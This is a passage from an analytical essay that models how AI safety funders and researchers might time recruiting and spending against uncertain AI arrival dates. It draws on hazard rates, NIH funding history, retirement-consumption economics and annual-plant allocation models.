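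Over three years, two hours of mentoring a week comes to 0.15 researcher-years, and half a researcher-year is nearly seven hours a week. Close supervision may well take that long, but four researcher-years would mean more than one full-time mentor for each trainee. If the lower figures are right, the number of trainees a mentor can handle well limits growth much more than the research time that mentoring uses up.

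Limited mentoring capacity also changes when research happens. When output was proportional to effort, the simple model had everyone mentor first and do research later. If a mentor can take on only one trainee every two years, and each trainee takes half a researcher-year, mentoring takes up at most a quarter of the mentor's time and leaves the rest for research from the start. Direct research then grows with the number of experienced people, without the long period of no research that made the earlier plan risky.

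### Why rapid growth costs more

A fixed limit on trainees per mentor is a simplification. A mentor can usually take on one more person, but everyone then gets worse supervision. Economists describe this with costs that rise more than proportionally with the speed of expansion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) apply the idea to science in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, arguing that building a new laboratory causes disruption and that building five at once probably causes more than five times as much.

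Suppose a planner wants 100 more researchers within five years, and the cost of recruiting in any year is proportional to the square of the number recruited. Hiring all 100 in the last year costs 10,000 units, while hiring 20 a year costs 400 units annually, or 2,000 in total. This saving is a reason to start now. If hiring quickly cost no more than hiring gradually, the planner might well wait, because AI could arrive first or the research needs could become clearer.

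Uncertainty about when AI will arrive shifts hiring slightly towards later years, because the planner avoids any costs scheduled after it arrives. If AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, the schedule with the lowest expected cost is to hire 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 people in successive years.

Without a fixed target, the planner should recruit each year until the last person takes up as much researcher time as their future research is worth. Say AI will arrive in exactly ten years, training takes three, and each extra recruit in a given year takes up 0.07 researcher-years more than the one before. Someone recruited at the start will do seven years of research, so the planner begins by recruiting at a rate of 100 a year. The rate falls to 50 a year by year 3.5 and to zero at year 7. Half of all the recruits join in the first two years or so, although the field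 keeps growing after that.

If the cost depends instead on the number of recruits per existing researcher, a small field can't absorb 100 people at once. Recruiting can then rise at first as the field grows and later fall as AI's arrival approaches.

Climate economists have found the same pattern, although climate change has no arrival date. Clean power plants and insulated buildings, like trained researchers, take time to build up and then remain useful for years. In *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2018) conclude that substantial investment should begin early even if the best carbon price starts low and rises gradually. In an earlier version, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues describe the best path of effort as bell-shaped and concentrated in the short run. So a steadily growing danger does not by itself mean that investment in the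 capacity to deal with it should grow steadily too.

### What happened when biomedical funding doubled

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US biomedical research, is a real case of rapid expansion. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then stopped growing. By 2007, inflation had cut its value to 6.6 percent below the 2004 level.

Funding grew much faster than the supply of senior scientists could. Freeman and Van Reenen show that the number of postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD) rose rapidly during the doubling, while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad because American universities could not produce PhDs quickly enough.

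Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, found that biomedical PhD students chose to enrol based on current wages and funding, without forecasting the job market they would graduate into. Each additional student place funded by the NIH brought in about one more student in the same year. Because a biomedical PhD typically takes more than five years, many of these students finished just as the NIH budget stopped growing.

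The young researchers bore much of the adjustment. Between 2003 and 2006, applications for the main research grant from people who had never held one rose from 8,377 to 9,399, while awards fell from 1,720 to 1,384. Their success rate dropped from 20.5 to 14.7 percent. The rate for experienced applicants also fell, from 35.1 to 23.6 percent, but remained much higher.

Part of the trouble was that most NIH grants last four years, so three quarters of a stable budget is already committed when the year begins, as *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, 2012) points out. Any change in the total falls entirely on new grants, so the percentage change in their funding is four times as large. In the paper's model, when the budget doubles in five equal steps, funding for new grants rises by 80 percent in the first year and falls by 31 percent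 in the first year after growth ends. The paper calls these swings euphoria and hangover. The real swings were smaller, with a 31 percent rise in 1999 and a 5 percent fall after the doubling, but the average age of first-time grant winners still rose by two years.

Larson and colleagues calculated that a schedule with a small first increase, larger middle increases and a small last increase would still have doubled the budget in five years, but would have limited the initial jump to 42 percent and avoided the later fall. The same calculation applies to AI safety funders who make multi-year grants.

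Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear sign in publication numbers that the doubling produced more research, and they suspect that gradual growth would have achieved more. They also admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money, and that the quality of the articles may have improved.

Their advice to grow slowly assumes that the goal is a permanently larger research system, whereas a safety planner has a deadline. If AI arrives before the slump that follows a funding surge, the field gets the benefits of the surge without the later harm. A high chance of AI arriving soon is therefore a reason to accept more disruption than the NIH should have. But supervisors would still be in short supply, and that shortage slowed the growth of independent research at the NIH even while the money was still coming in.

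### When recruits run short

Even with enough mentors, a field eventually runs out of suitable people. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) reviews models that treat a research topic like an infection. Scientists encounter an idea, and some adopt it, publish on it and teach it to others. For many parameter values, the number of adopters follows a logistic curve, which rises at an increasing rate and then levels off as fewer people remain to be reached.

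Suppose the 24 percent growth rate applies only while recruits are plentiful, and falls in proportion to the share of the pool that has already joined. Recruiting then rises and later falls, even if AI is far off. A field of 100 people with a pool of 1,000 adds 22 people a year at the start and 60 a year around year nine, when half the pool has joined. By year 18, when the field has 900 members, it is again adding 22 a year.

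Many people seem to want to work in AI safety. About 2,200 applied for the 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Yet some of the same fellowships leave places empty, which suggests that they consider only a small share of applicants good enough. Lowering admission standards can also use up mentors' time on trainees who drop out and never become mentors themselves. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that when the NIH funded a larger share of graduate students, fewer finished within six years, possibly in part because the extra students were more likely to drop out.

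## When does effort peak before the expected arrival date?

Spending can peak and then fall, while direct research only levels off, because money, unlike a workforce, gets used up. Political goodwill may also get used up. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats asking AI developers or policymakers for favours as drawing on a stock of trust, skills and people that would otherwise keep growing.

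Call the stock K and the effort that uses it up x. If the stock grows at rate r, then

**dK/dt = rK − x**

and effort x yields x to the power η units of research a year. A fund of $100 million that earns 10 percent and spends $8 million a year grows by $2 million a year. The planner again maximises expected research at arrival. Assume for now that any money left when AI arrives is worthless.

### The growth rule

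The comparison that determined how fast direct research grows during recruiting also applies to money, with r in place of g. A dollar moved from this year's budget to next year's earns r, but AI may arrive first, with probability h. Under the best plan, moving a dollar gains nothing, so the research bought by the last dollar spent each year must change at a rate of h − r per year.

A 1 percent increase in spending lowers the yield of the last dollar by 1 − η percent. Planned effort therefore grows at

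**(r − h) / (1 − η)**

per year. Take r at 10 percent and η at 0.5. With a hazard of 4 percent, effort grows by 12 percent a year, and with a hazard of 16 percent it shrinks by 12 percent a year. When the hazard equals r, effort stands still. If the hazard is rising, that moment is the peak.

For money, the formula holds until AI arrives. It determines the shape of the spending path, and the size of the fund determines the level, because all planned spending, discounted to the start at rate r, must add up to the initial fund.

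The relevant r is the return the fund earns if AI has not yet arrived. This matters to a donor whose wealth is in AI companies, because those shares may do badly if AI is slow to arrive.

The economist Menahem Yaari derived this kind of rule in the 1960s for a person who does not know how long they will live. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) gives the example of a 65-year-old with $100 in savings, whose interest offsets impatience. The retiree plans to spend $4.61 a year at 65, $3.59 at 90 and $2.18 at 100. Spending at 100 is 47 percent of the starting level, although the chance of living that long is 5 percent. The decline is gentle because the example assumes that people suffer badly in lean years. A research funder with η at 0.5 has much less reason to avoid lean years. With the same survival chances and no growth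 in the fund, the funder's planned spending after 35 years would be 0.25 percent of the starting level.

### A worked plan

We can apply the rule to the rising hazard from the recruiting example, which starts at zero, rises by 1.57 percentage points each year and puts the expected arrival date ten years away. The fund starts with $100 million, r is 10 percent and η is 0.5.

| Year | Chance that AI has not arrived | Planned spending ($ million a year) | Money left ($ million) | Share of remaining money spent per year |
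|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8.5 | 100 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 93% | 13.4 | 97 | 13.8% |
| 6.4 | 73% | 16.0 | 76 | 21.1% |
| 10 | 46% | 13.0 | 43 | 30.0% |
| 15 | 17% | 5.0 | 11 | 43.5% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 57.9% |

Spending peaks at year 6.4, when the hazard reaches 10 percent. After that, annual spending falls in dollars but keeps rising as a share of the remaining money, so a funder who sets budgets as a percentage of the endowment would see that percentage rise every year.

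The returns exponent η changes how steep the hump in planned spending is, but not when it peaks. With η at 0.3, spending starts at $9.4 million and peaks at $14.8 million at year 6.4. With η at 0.8, it starts at $4.4 million and peaks at $21.5 million, also at year 6.4.

### Sorting the cases

The shape of the planned path depends only on how the hazard compares with r over time. The examples in this table again use r = 10 percent and η = 0.5.

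| Hazard compared with r | Planned path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above r from the start, and staying there | Front-loaded | At a constant hazard of 20%, effort falls by 20% a year |
| Below r at first, then above it | Hump-shaped | If the hazard rises from zero by 1.57 points a year, effort peaks at year 6.4 |
| Always below r | Rising until arrival | At a constant hazard of 6%, effort grows by 8% a year |
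| Zero until a known date | Rising until arrival | If AI arrives in exactly ten years, effort grows to 7.4 times its initial level |

In the first row, the funder spends 30 percent of the remaining money each year. In the third, the funder spends only 2 percent, and at a constant hazard of 5 percent or less there is no best plan, because postponing more of the spending always raises the expected total. This happens whenever η × r is at least as large as h, just as recruiting had no best plan when growth was too fast for the hazard.

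Under the five-year arrival table, in which the hazard starts at 20 percent and climbs to 100, spending should be front-loaded at any r below 20 percent. People who expect AI very soon and people who expect it much later can therefore disagree about whether spending should rise or fall next year, even if they agree about everything else in the model.

*Consumption over the life cycle* (Hansen and İmrohoroğlu, 2008) offers a rough test from household spending. In the paper, people without annuities spend more each year as long as the interest they earn outweighs their impatience and their chance of dying, and less each year after that. If interest only just offsets impatience, spending falls from the start. With full annuities, spending stays flat or rises. But when people whose spending would be flat with full annuities hold only 30 percent of their wealth in them, their spending path hardly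 differs from that of people with none. A safety funder who found a way to bet a small part of the endowment on AI arriving late would probably not need to change the spending plan much either.

Spending by American households does rise and then fall with age. One estimate that Hansen and İmrohoroğlu cite puts the peak at age 52, with spending 29 percent above its level at 25. Their full model, which includes social security, gives a later and larger peak. *Can mortality risk explain the consumption hump?* (Feigenbaum 2008) roughly reproduces the hump's size and timing from mortality risk alone. Economists have also attributed the hump to family size, uncertain incomes and limits on borrowing. So a peak and decline in safety spending would not show that funders followed the rule.

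### The growth rate and the expected date

For a hazard that rises in a straight line from zero, the peak date has a simple formula. If the hazard climbs by an amount a each year, the survival curve is half of a bell curve, and the area under it gives M = √(π/2a). Turned round, a is π/(2M²). The hazard reaches r after r/a years, so

**peak date = 2rM²/π**

This comes before the expected arrival date M only if

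**r < π/(2M), which is about 1.57/M**

The next table gives the peak date for a range of cases, with the chance that AI arrives before the peak in brackets.

| Expected arrival date (M) | r = 10% | r = 25% | r = 40% | Peak comes before M if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Year 1.6 (8%) | Year 4.0 (39%) | Year 6.4 (72%) | 31% |
| 10 years | Year 6.4 (27%) | Year 15.9 (86%) | Year 25.5 (99.4%) | 16% |
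| 20 years | Year 25.5 (72%) | Year 63.7 (99.97%) | Year 101.9 (almost 100%) | 8% |

Doubling the growth rate doubles the time until effort peaks, while doubling the expected time until AI arrives quadruples it. A funder who earns 10 percent a year should plan for effort to peak within 2 years if AI is expected in 5 years, but after 25 years if AI is expected in 20.

In six of the nine cases, AI has at least a 72 percent chance of arriving before the planned peak. A funder in these cases would usually spend more every year until AI arrived, so whether a plan is hump-shaped or rising matters in practice mainly when r is below the threshold in the last column.

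Recruiting has a threshold of its own. It ends when g × m falls to 1, and under this hazard the expected remaining time at date M is 0.46 × M. Recruiting therefore ends before M if

**g < 2.17/M**

With M at ten years, recruiting should end before M if the field can grow by less than about 22 percent a year, while spending should peak before M only if money grows by less than 16 percent. The thresholds differ because spending depends on the present hazard, h, while recruiting depends on the whole remaining wait, which is shorter than 1/h when the hazard will keep rising. If people and money can both grow at 20 percent a year, the field should stop recruiting at year 8.7 and funders should keep raising their spending until year 12.7. The 2.17 figure assumes that newcomers need no training. With a training period, recruiting can end before M even at a higher growth rate.

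### What a mistimed plan costs

The exact shape of the spending path has only a modest effect on expected research. For the earlier $100 million fund, with M at ten years, r at 10 percent and η at 0.5, spending only the interest, $10 million a year until AI arrives, gives 8 percent less expected research than the best plan. Spending 18 percent of the remaining money every year gives less than 3 percent below the best, even though this spending declines from the first day and never peaks.

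A slow start reduces expected research far more. If the funder spends nothing for five years and then follows the best plan available, expected research is 28 percent lower. The hump is a reason to increase spending over the first six years rather than save everything for the peak.

The losses also depend on η. When η is 0.8, heavy spending in a single year is less wasteful, so the best plan concentrates its spending more. Spending only the interest then loses 15 percent of expected research.

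Treating the expected date as certain reduces expected research by 11 percent. The funder would raise spending by 20 percent a year and run out of money at year ten, with a 46 percent chance that AI arrives later. Dasgupta and Stiglitz proved that in their resource problem no single invention date can stand in for an uncertain one, and warned that using the average could cause large errors. The loss is smaller here because the research done before year ten keeps its value.

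### Growth that slows down

A fund or movement can't keep growing by 25 or 40 percent a year for decades, so the later dates in the peak table are unrealistic. As growth slows, r falls while the hazard rises, so the two meet earlier and effort peaks much sooner.

Cook and Corlouer guessed that money for AI safety was growing by 20 percent a year in 2022 and that this would fall to 8.5 percent, roughly the historical return on American shares, over about ten years. In their separate model of skills, people and trust, growth starts at 40 percent and falls to 20 percent. If the gap between the initial and final rates closes by about a fifth each year, and M is ten years, these guesses give the following peaks:

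| Stock | Peak if growth stays at its initial rate | Peak if growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| Money (20% falling to 8.5%) | Year 12.7 | Year 7.2 |
| Skills, people and trust (40% falling to 20%) | Year 25.5 | Year 13.6 |

For money, the slowdown moves the peak from after the expected arrival date to before it.

The initial growth rate is hard to estimate. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the effective altruism movement, which supplied most of this money, had $10 billion in 2015 and $32.3 billion in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion of the 2022 figure, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the article's publication. Without his fortune, the money grew by only about 6 percent a year. If growth held steady at that rate, spending would peak at year 3.8. When most of the money comes from a few donors, a change in one donor's wealth can move the recommended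 peak by most of a decade.

### A hazard that falls again

Many forecasts imply a hazard that eventually declines, unlike the straight-line hazard, which rises forever. Forecasters often describe the arrival date with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. Its hazard rises to a maximum and then declines slowly towards zero, and *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution* (1990) examines where that maximum occurs. Engineers use the same distribution for parts that become less likely to fail as they age, and Minitab's *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data* gives electronic components as an example.

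80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave a 25 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. A log-normal curve can be fitted to these two points by treating them as three and seven years away. Its hazard, the yearly rate of arrival given that AGI hasn't arrived yet, peaks at 11.5 percent after about two years, then falls to 7.9 percent by year ten and 5.6 percent by year twenty.

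If the fund grows by 12 percent a year, the hazard stays below the growth rate and planned spending always rises. At 10 percent growth and an η of 0.5, spending rises by 8 percent in the first year, returns to its starting level by about year five, and then climbs to 2.2 times that level by year twenty. This funder can keep the budget almost flat for the first ten years. A hump this small doesn't justify a confident plan, because a difference of two percentage points in growth determines whether spending dips at all.

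The later rise also brings back the problem of endless postponement. A log-normal hazard falls towards zero while the money keeps compounding at 10 percent, so without a final date the planner always gains by saving more for the distant future. The growth rule still describes the best path if the planner sets a date after which research no longer counts, or if r eventually falls too.

The fall in the hazard may only reflect the choice of a log-normal curve, whose hazard eventually falls whatever forecasters think about the distant future. But some forecasts imply a fall without any curve. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that by January 2030 an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. These chances imply an average hazard of about 26 percent a year from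 mid-2026 to January 2030 and 14 percent a year over the following five years. Such AI may come well before transformative AI, and the forecast assumes that no government slows development. If we treated its arrival as the arrival of transformative AI anyway, a fund growing by 20 percent a year should cut its spending until 2030 and then increase it.

There are two good reasons for a hazard to fall. The AI Futures Project, which publishes models of AI timelines, expects growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow later on, which spreads the later arrival dates over more years. Years without AI are also evidence that it is hard to build. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to build, with a constant hazard of 30 percent, or hard, with a constant hazard of 5 percent. The average hazard starts at 17.5 percent and falls to 6.9 percent after ten years without AI,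 as the hard case becomes more likely. With r at 10 percent, planned spending falls for five and a half years and then rises.

A funder who follows this plan has not changed their mind. Halevy, an economist, proved that a person with consistent preferences over time becomes less impatient if the hazard falls. Keeping enough money for the second rise is difficult in practice, since there is a 53 percent chance that AI arrives before that rise begins.

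### Changing forecasts and leftover money

The analysis so far assumes that the planner learns nothing except whether AI has arrived. In practice, forecasts change often. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020. According to 80,000 Hours, the timeline shortened for years, but the median date then moved later by two years in the year before February 2026.

Huang and colleagues compared two people who start with the same survival chances. One knows exactly how the hazard will change, while the other will see it change unpredictably and can adjust their spending. Whether the second person should spend more or less at the start depends on how quickly returns diminish, which η measures. Among retirees who strongly dislike lean years, the person who can adjust spends more at first because they can cut back later. If η is between 0 and 1, that person should instead start a little lower and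 keep money for when the forecast becomes clearer. The difference is small in their numerical examples, so an expected change in forecasts gives a funder little reason to wait.

Leftover money has a larger effect. A charity that still has funds when transformative AI arrives can perhaps use them for something else. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* counts this as a benefit of saving, in a model where a funder invests at first, spends most near the median arrival date and then cuts back. Dasgupta and Stiglitz analyzed a parallel case in natural resources. If an invention will make a resource worthless, its owners hold on to it only if the price rises at the interest rate plus the full hazard rate. If the resource will keep part of its value, they need compensation only for the part they would lose.

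For a safety fund, spending therefore peaks when

**r = h × (share of the money's value lost on arrival)**

If money always keeps half its value when AI arrives, the fund should keep increasing its spending until the hazard is twice r. In the ten-year example, this moves the peak from year 6.4 to year 12.7, after the expected arrival date. A funder who cares only about AI safety and one who also supports other causes can reasonably follow quite different schedules with the same forecast.

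### Research that goes out of date

Expected research at arrival has so far counted work from every past year equally. Some safety work lasts, but an evaluation of a current AI model may be useless once developers replace the model. If research loses its usefulness at a rate κ per year, a share e^(−κn) remains after n years, and the planner maximises the expected amount of research still useful when AI arrives.

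If κ is zero, work done this year counts whenever AI arrives later, so its weight is the survival probability. If work lasts only a few weeks, it counts only if AI arrives in those weeks, so its weight is proportional to the arrival density. The best path for such very short-lived work grows at

**(r + growth rate of p) / (1 − η)**

per year. At the most likely arrival date, the density is momentarily flat, so its growth rate is zero. The money is still growing at r, which means that effort is still rising. It peaks only later, when the density is falling by r per year.

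For the straight-line hazard with the expected arrival date M at year 10, the most likely arrival date is year 8.0. With r at 10 percent, effort on durable work peaks at year 6.4, before both dates, while effort on very short-lived work peaks at about year 11.8, after both.

| Loss of usefulness per year (κ) | Share still useful after two years | Peak of planned effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Year 6.4 |
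| 3% | 94% | Year 7.1 |
| 12% | 79% | Year 8.4 |
| 25% | 61% | Year 9.4 |
| 50% | 37% | Year 10.2 |
| Very short-lived | Close to 0% | Year 11.8 |

The rates in the middle rows come from Cook and Corlouer. They guessed in 2022 that between 1 and 30 percent of research on large language models would still be useful if AI arrived in 2050, which works out at a loss of about 12 or 3 percent a year. They chose 3 percent for their main model. They used 25 percent for influence over AI developers, since the companies that listen to safety researchers may lose their lead to others. For direct work such as applying safety ideas to current systems, they used 50 percent. (Their article says that 37 percent of direct work survives the first year at this rate, but it takes two years to fall that far.)

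In the model of direct work in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, effort also peaks after the most likely arrival date. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this "super counterintuitive" and asked whether it counted against the model. The result makes sense for work that doesn't last. A funder who reaches the most likely date without AI has more money than before, the danger in the coming months is nearly as great, and most of the earlier work has expired.

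The low starting level of such a plan is harder to defend. The straight-line hazard rules out AI arriving on the first day, so the plan puts no effort into very short-lived work at the start. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge the same weakness in their log-normal forecast, which makes arrival in the next few years very unlikely. They say that taking early arrival more seriously would raise initial spending. Anyone who thinks AI could arrive this year has a reason to do some short-lived work now, whenever effort peaks later.

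If the hazard rate of AI arrival is constant, how long safety work stays useful does not affect the timing of effort, because the probability that AI has not yet arrived and the arrival density fall at the same rate. Waiting helps short-lived work only when the hazard rate will rise.

Most funders pay for both very short-lived and durable work from the same budget. If each kind has its own diminishing returns with the same η, and the results add up, the best ratio of short-lived to durable spending is proportional to the hazard raised to the power 1/(1 − η). With η at 0.5, the ratio quadruples when the hazard doubles. The ratio doesn't depend on the growth rate r, so a funder can tell how the mix should change without knowing what the endowment will earn. When the hazard is low, most of the money should go to research that will last, and the share for testing and fixing current systems should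 grow as arrival becomes more likely.

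## What changes if the first results matter most?

So far, every unit of research has counted equally, but early results may well matter more. If nobody can tell whether an AI system is deceiving its developers, the first method that works is worth much more than the tenth.

Let V(R) be the chance of a good outcome if the field has done R units of research when AI arrives. The planner now maximises the average of V over all arrival dates, rather than the average of R. The best plan stays the same if V is a straight line. It also stays the same if the arrival date is known, because the plan that produces the most research also gives the highest V, as Koshkin and colleagues point out in their work on plants.

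### How V changes the value of each year's research

An extra unit of research in year three helps if AI arrives in year three or any later year. How much it helps depends on the slope of V, written V′, which is the amount that one more unit adds to the chance of a good outcome. So

**weight of research in year three = p₃ × V′(R₃) + p₄ × V′(R₄) + p₅ × V′(R₅) + …**

where R₃ is all the research done by the end of year three. If the slope is always 1, the weight is just the survival probability.

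Suppose the field does one unit of work a year, the arrival chances match the first section's five-year table, and V is proportional to log(1 + R). The slope of V is then proportional to 1/(1 + R), which falls from 1/2 at the end of year one to 1/6 at the end of year five. This section's table gives each year's weight relative to year one's.

| Year | Straight-line V | V proportional to log(1 + R) |
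|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 4 | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |

If V flattens as research accumulates, the best time for effort moves earlier. Late research helps only if AI arrives late, and by then the field has done so much that a little more hardly matters. Early research also helps if AI arrives early, when there is little other research to rely on.

In continuous time, the weight of research falls at a yearly rate of

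**h × (slope of V now) / (average slope of V when AI arrives, if it has not arrived yet)**

This replaces the hazard h in the spending rule. Suppose the hazard is 8 percent, money grows by 10 percent and η is 0.5. If V is linear, spending should grow by 4 percent a year. If V's current slope is twice its later average, the effective hazard is 16 percent, and spending should shrink by 12 percent a year.

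Recruiting changes even more. If V is proportional to log(1 + R), with R in person-years per initial researcher, the best single switch from recruiting to research under the earlier rising hazard comes at about year 3 instead of year 12.5. Switching earlier reduces the chance of having no research when AI arrives from 71 to 7 percent, but it also reduces expected research by 44 percent.

### Why V might flatten

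One reason for V to flatten is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. V(R) is then the chance that it takes no more than R units of research to solve. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* argues that someone who has no idea even of the scale of a problem should use a power law. If D units of research have failed to solve it, the chance that it needs more than another R units is

**(D / (D + R))^θ**

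where θ sets how likely extreme difficulty is. If θ is 1, repeating all the work done so far gives an even chance of success, and repeating it again adds only 17 percentage points. When θ is small, V is close to θ × log(1 + R/D), so using log(1 + R) amounts to assuming that the field has already done one unit of research.

The essay does not give a value for θ, but suggests estimating it from a broad class of previously solved problems. That is a weak basis for a problem like AI safety, but the qualitative point holds as long as the planner thinks the problem may be easy and may also be very hard. The first units of research then have a chance of being enough, and each later unit helps only if all the earlier ones were not enough.

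### Two possible arrival dates

Suppose AI will arrive in year 4 or year 16, with equal chances. The growth rate g is 25 percent, everyone recruits at first, and the whole field makes a single switch to research at year s. Each initial researcher has then become e^(0.25s) researchers, who produce

**e^(0.25s) × (4 − s) or e^(0.25s) × (16 − s)**

person-years of research by the time AI arrives, or none if it arrives before the switch.

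With a straight-line V, every delay up to year 4 raises the average, because field growth is worth more than the lost research. After year 4, the planner has given up on the early case, so only the year-16 case affects when to switch. The known-date rule then puts the switch four years earlier, at year 12.

In the curved case, V is 0.2 × log(1 + R), which gives every plan in the example a chance of success between 0 and 88 percent.

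| Switch to research | Research if AI arrives in year 4 | Research if AI arrives in year 16 | Average research | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 44.4% |
| Year 1.9 | 3.4 | 22.7 | 13.0 | 46.4% |
| Year 4 | 0 | 32.6 | 16.3 | 35.2% |
| Year 12 | 0 | 80.3 | 40.2 | 44.0% |

The best time to switch is now about year 2. Switching then produces less than a third as much research on average as switching at year 12, but gives a better chance of success. If the field plans to switch at year 12 and AI arrives in year 4, no research has been done. If it switches at year 1.9, it has done 3.4 person-years of research per initial researcher by the start of year 4, which gives a 30 percent chance of success. With this earlier switch, a unit of research done before year 4 has more than six times the weight of a later unit, compared with only twice the weight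 if V were a straight line.

The two planners also differ in how likely the early case, year 4, must be before they protect it. The straight-line planner requires a chance above 94 percent, while the other requires at least 46 percent.

A 50 percent chance is only just above 46 percent, so small changes can reverse the result. If the field has already done 1.5 person-years of research per current researcher instead of one, the best time to switch jumps from about year 2 to year 12. It also jumps if a good outcome in year 16 is worth 20 percent more than one in year 4.

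Such differences in value are plausible. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighting each arrival date by its probability and by how much good work can do if AI arrives then. In its two estimates, a future without AI takeover is roughly 30 and 50 percent more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027. Neither estimate is higher for 2045 than for 2027. The note describes many of its inputs as guesses and says the ranking could easily have been different on another day. It still concludes that people who can do direct work now should concentrate on arrival within a few years, while funders should look closer to ten years ahead, since large sums take time to spend well.

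Much of this sensitivity comes from allowing only one switch. A planner who reaches year 4 without AI knows that it will arrive in year 16, and should go back to recruiting. With more switches allowed, the best plan is to recruit until year 2.1, do research until year 4, recruit again until year 12, and then do research until AI arrives. This plan raises the average chance of success to 54 percent. It is also far less sensitive, because the planner should skip the early research altogether only if a good outcome in year 16 is worth at least about 13 times as much as one in year 4.

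A straight-line planner gains nothing from this freedom and still recruits until year 12.

### When a little research achieves almost nothing

V may also be S-shaped if a few early results are useless on their own and success becomes likely only once several pieces fit together. Cook and Corlouer use a logistic curve, which starts almost flat, rises steeply and flattens again. A simple version in their appendix differs from the earlier spending model only in this curve.

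Before the steep part of V, the slope increases as research accumulates, so later research may be worth more than present research. The effective hazard is then lower than the real one. After the steep part, the slope falls and the effective hazard is higher than the real one.

In the two-date example, suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve, with a 2 percent chance with no research, 50 percent with R₀ person-years per initial researcher, and 98 percent with twice R₀. The table gives the average chance of success.

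| Research needed for an even chance (R₀) | Research from the start | Switch at year 2 | Switch at year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 51% |
| 10 | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| 40 | 5% | 9% | 50% |

When R₀ is 3, the field should start research at once, because it can then reach the steep part of the curve by year 4. When R₀ is 40, nothing the field does can make success likely by year 4, so the planner should accept that and prepare for year 16.

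Cook and Corlouer find the same two responses in their full model. If a funder can reach the steep part by spending, it should spend quickly until it does. Saving for a late arrival even though AI is expected soon makes sense only occasionally. It requires a low present chance of success, a steep rise that the funder can reach within a few decades, and a low risk of other catastrophes in the meantime. Influence over AI developers must also either stay affordable or not matter much.

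How fast a funder should spend also depends on how much money it has. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with ten times the money spends a much larger share of it each year, because it is close to the steep part of the curve. A funder with a tenth of the money saves so that it can reach the steep part later. With a curved V, when the field should switch to research also depends on the field's size.

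But a planner rarely knows where the steep part of the S-curve is. If the three values of R₀ in the table are equally likely, the three plans give average chances of 48, 47 and 51 percent, so the timing of a single switch hardly matters. Doing research for the first four years, recruiting until year 12 and then returning to research gives 54 percent. Averaging over many possible thresholds also smooths out the S-curve, and if the thresholds range widely enough, the result is the steadily flattening curve from the power law. The argument for saving because the problem is hard therefore requires the planner to be fairly sure how hard it is.

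### Annual plants and seasons of unknown length

Biologists have studied this problem since the 1970s. An annual plant can use its energy to grow leaves, which capture more energy, or to make seeds. Leaves correspond to recruits, seeds to research, and the frost that ends the season to the arrival of AI.

Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, found that in a season of known length, a plant should grow only leaves at first and then switch completely to seeds. When the season's length is random, the plant should switch gradually, and the more the length varies, the more gradual the switch should be.

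Uncertainty alone does not make the switch gradual. Amir and Cohen's *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants* (1990) compares two goals in random environments. A plant that maximises its average seed yield should still switch abruptly from making leaves to making seeds, whereas one that maximises the average logarithm of its yield should make both for a long period. The second plant produces fewer seeds on average, but its yield varies less and its line is less likely to die out. The abrupt result agrees with the straight-line recruiting model, which also maximises an average.

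In biology, the logarithm is justified because a plant's descendants multiply from year to year, so a single year without seeds ends the line however good the other years are. Koshkin and colleagues explain that this reasoning applies when the plants in a population tend to die at the same time. If they die at unrelated times, the survivors make up for the losses, and the average yield is the better measure.

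The arrival of AI would end preparation for everyone at once, like a hard frost. But it happens only once, with no later generations over which results multiply, so the biologists' reason for using a logarithm doesn't apply to AI safety, even though the mathematics does. A planner needs another reason to use one, such as not knowing how hard the problem is.

King and Roughgarden (1982), in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants*, solved the logarithmic case for seasons of random length. Koshkin and colleagues, who extended the solution to other curves, credit King and Roughgarden with being the first to find a period of mixed growth in a continuous-time model. The next table applies these solutions to a safety field that starts with no research, with g at 25 percent and AI equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 years.

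| V rises in line with | Share of the field doing research before the final switch | Everyone does research from | Final field size, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | None | Year 12 | 20 |
| √R | Everyone for two weeks, then 2% rising to 33% | Year 10 | 9.2 |
| log R | Everyone for 1.1 years, then 27% rising to 56% | Year 8.8 | 3.3 |
| −1/√R | Everyone for 3 years, then 50% rising to 67% | Year 8 | 1.7 |

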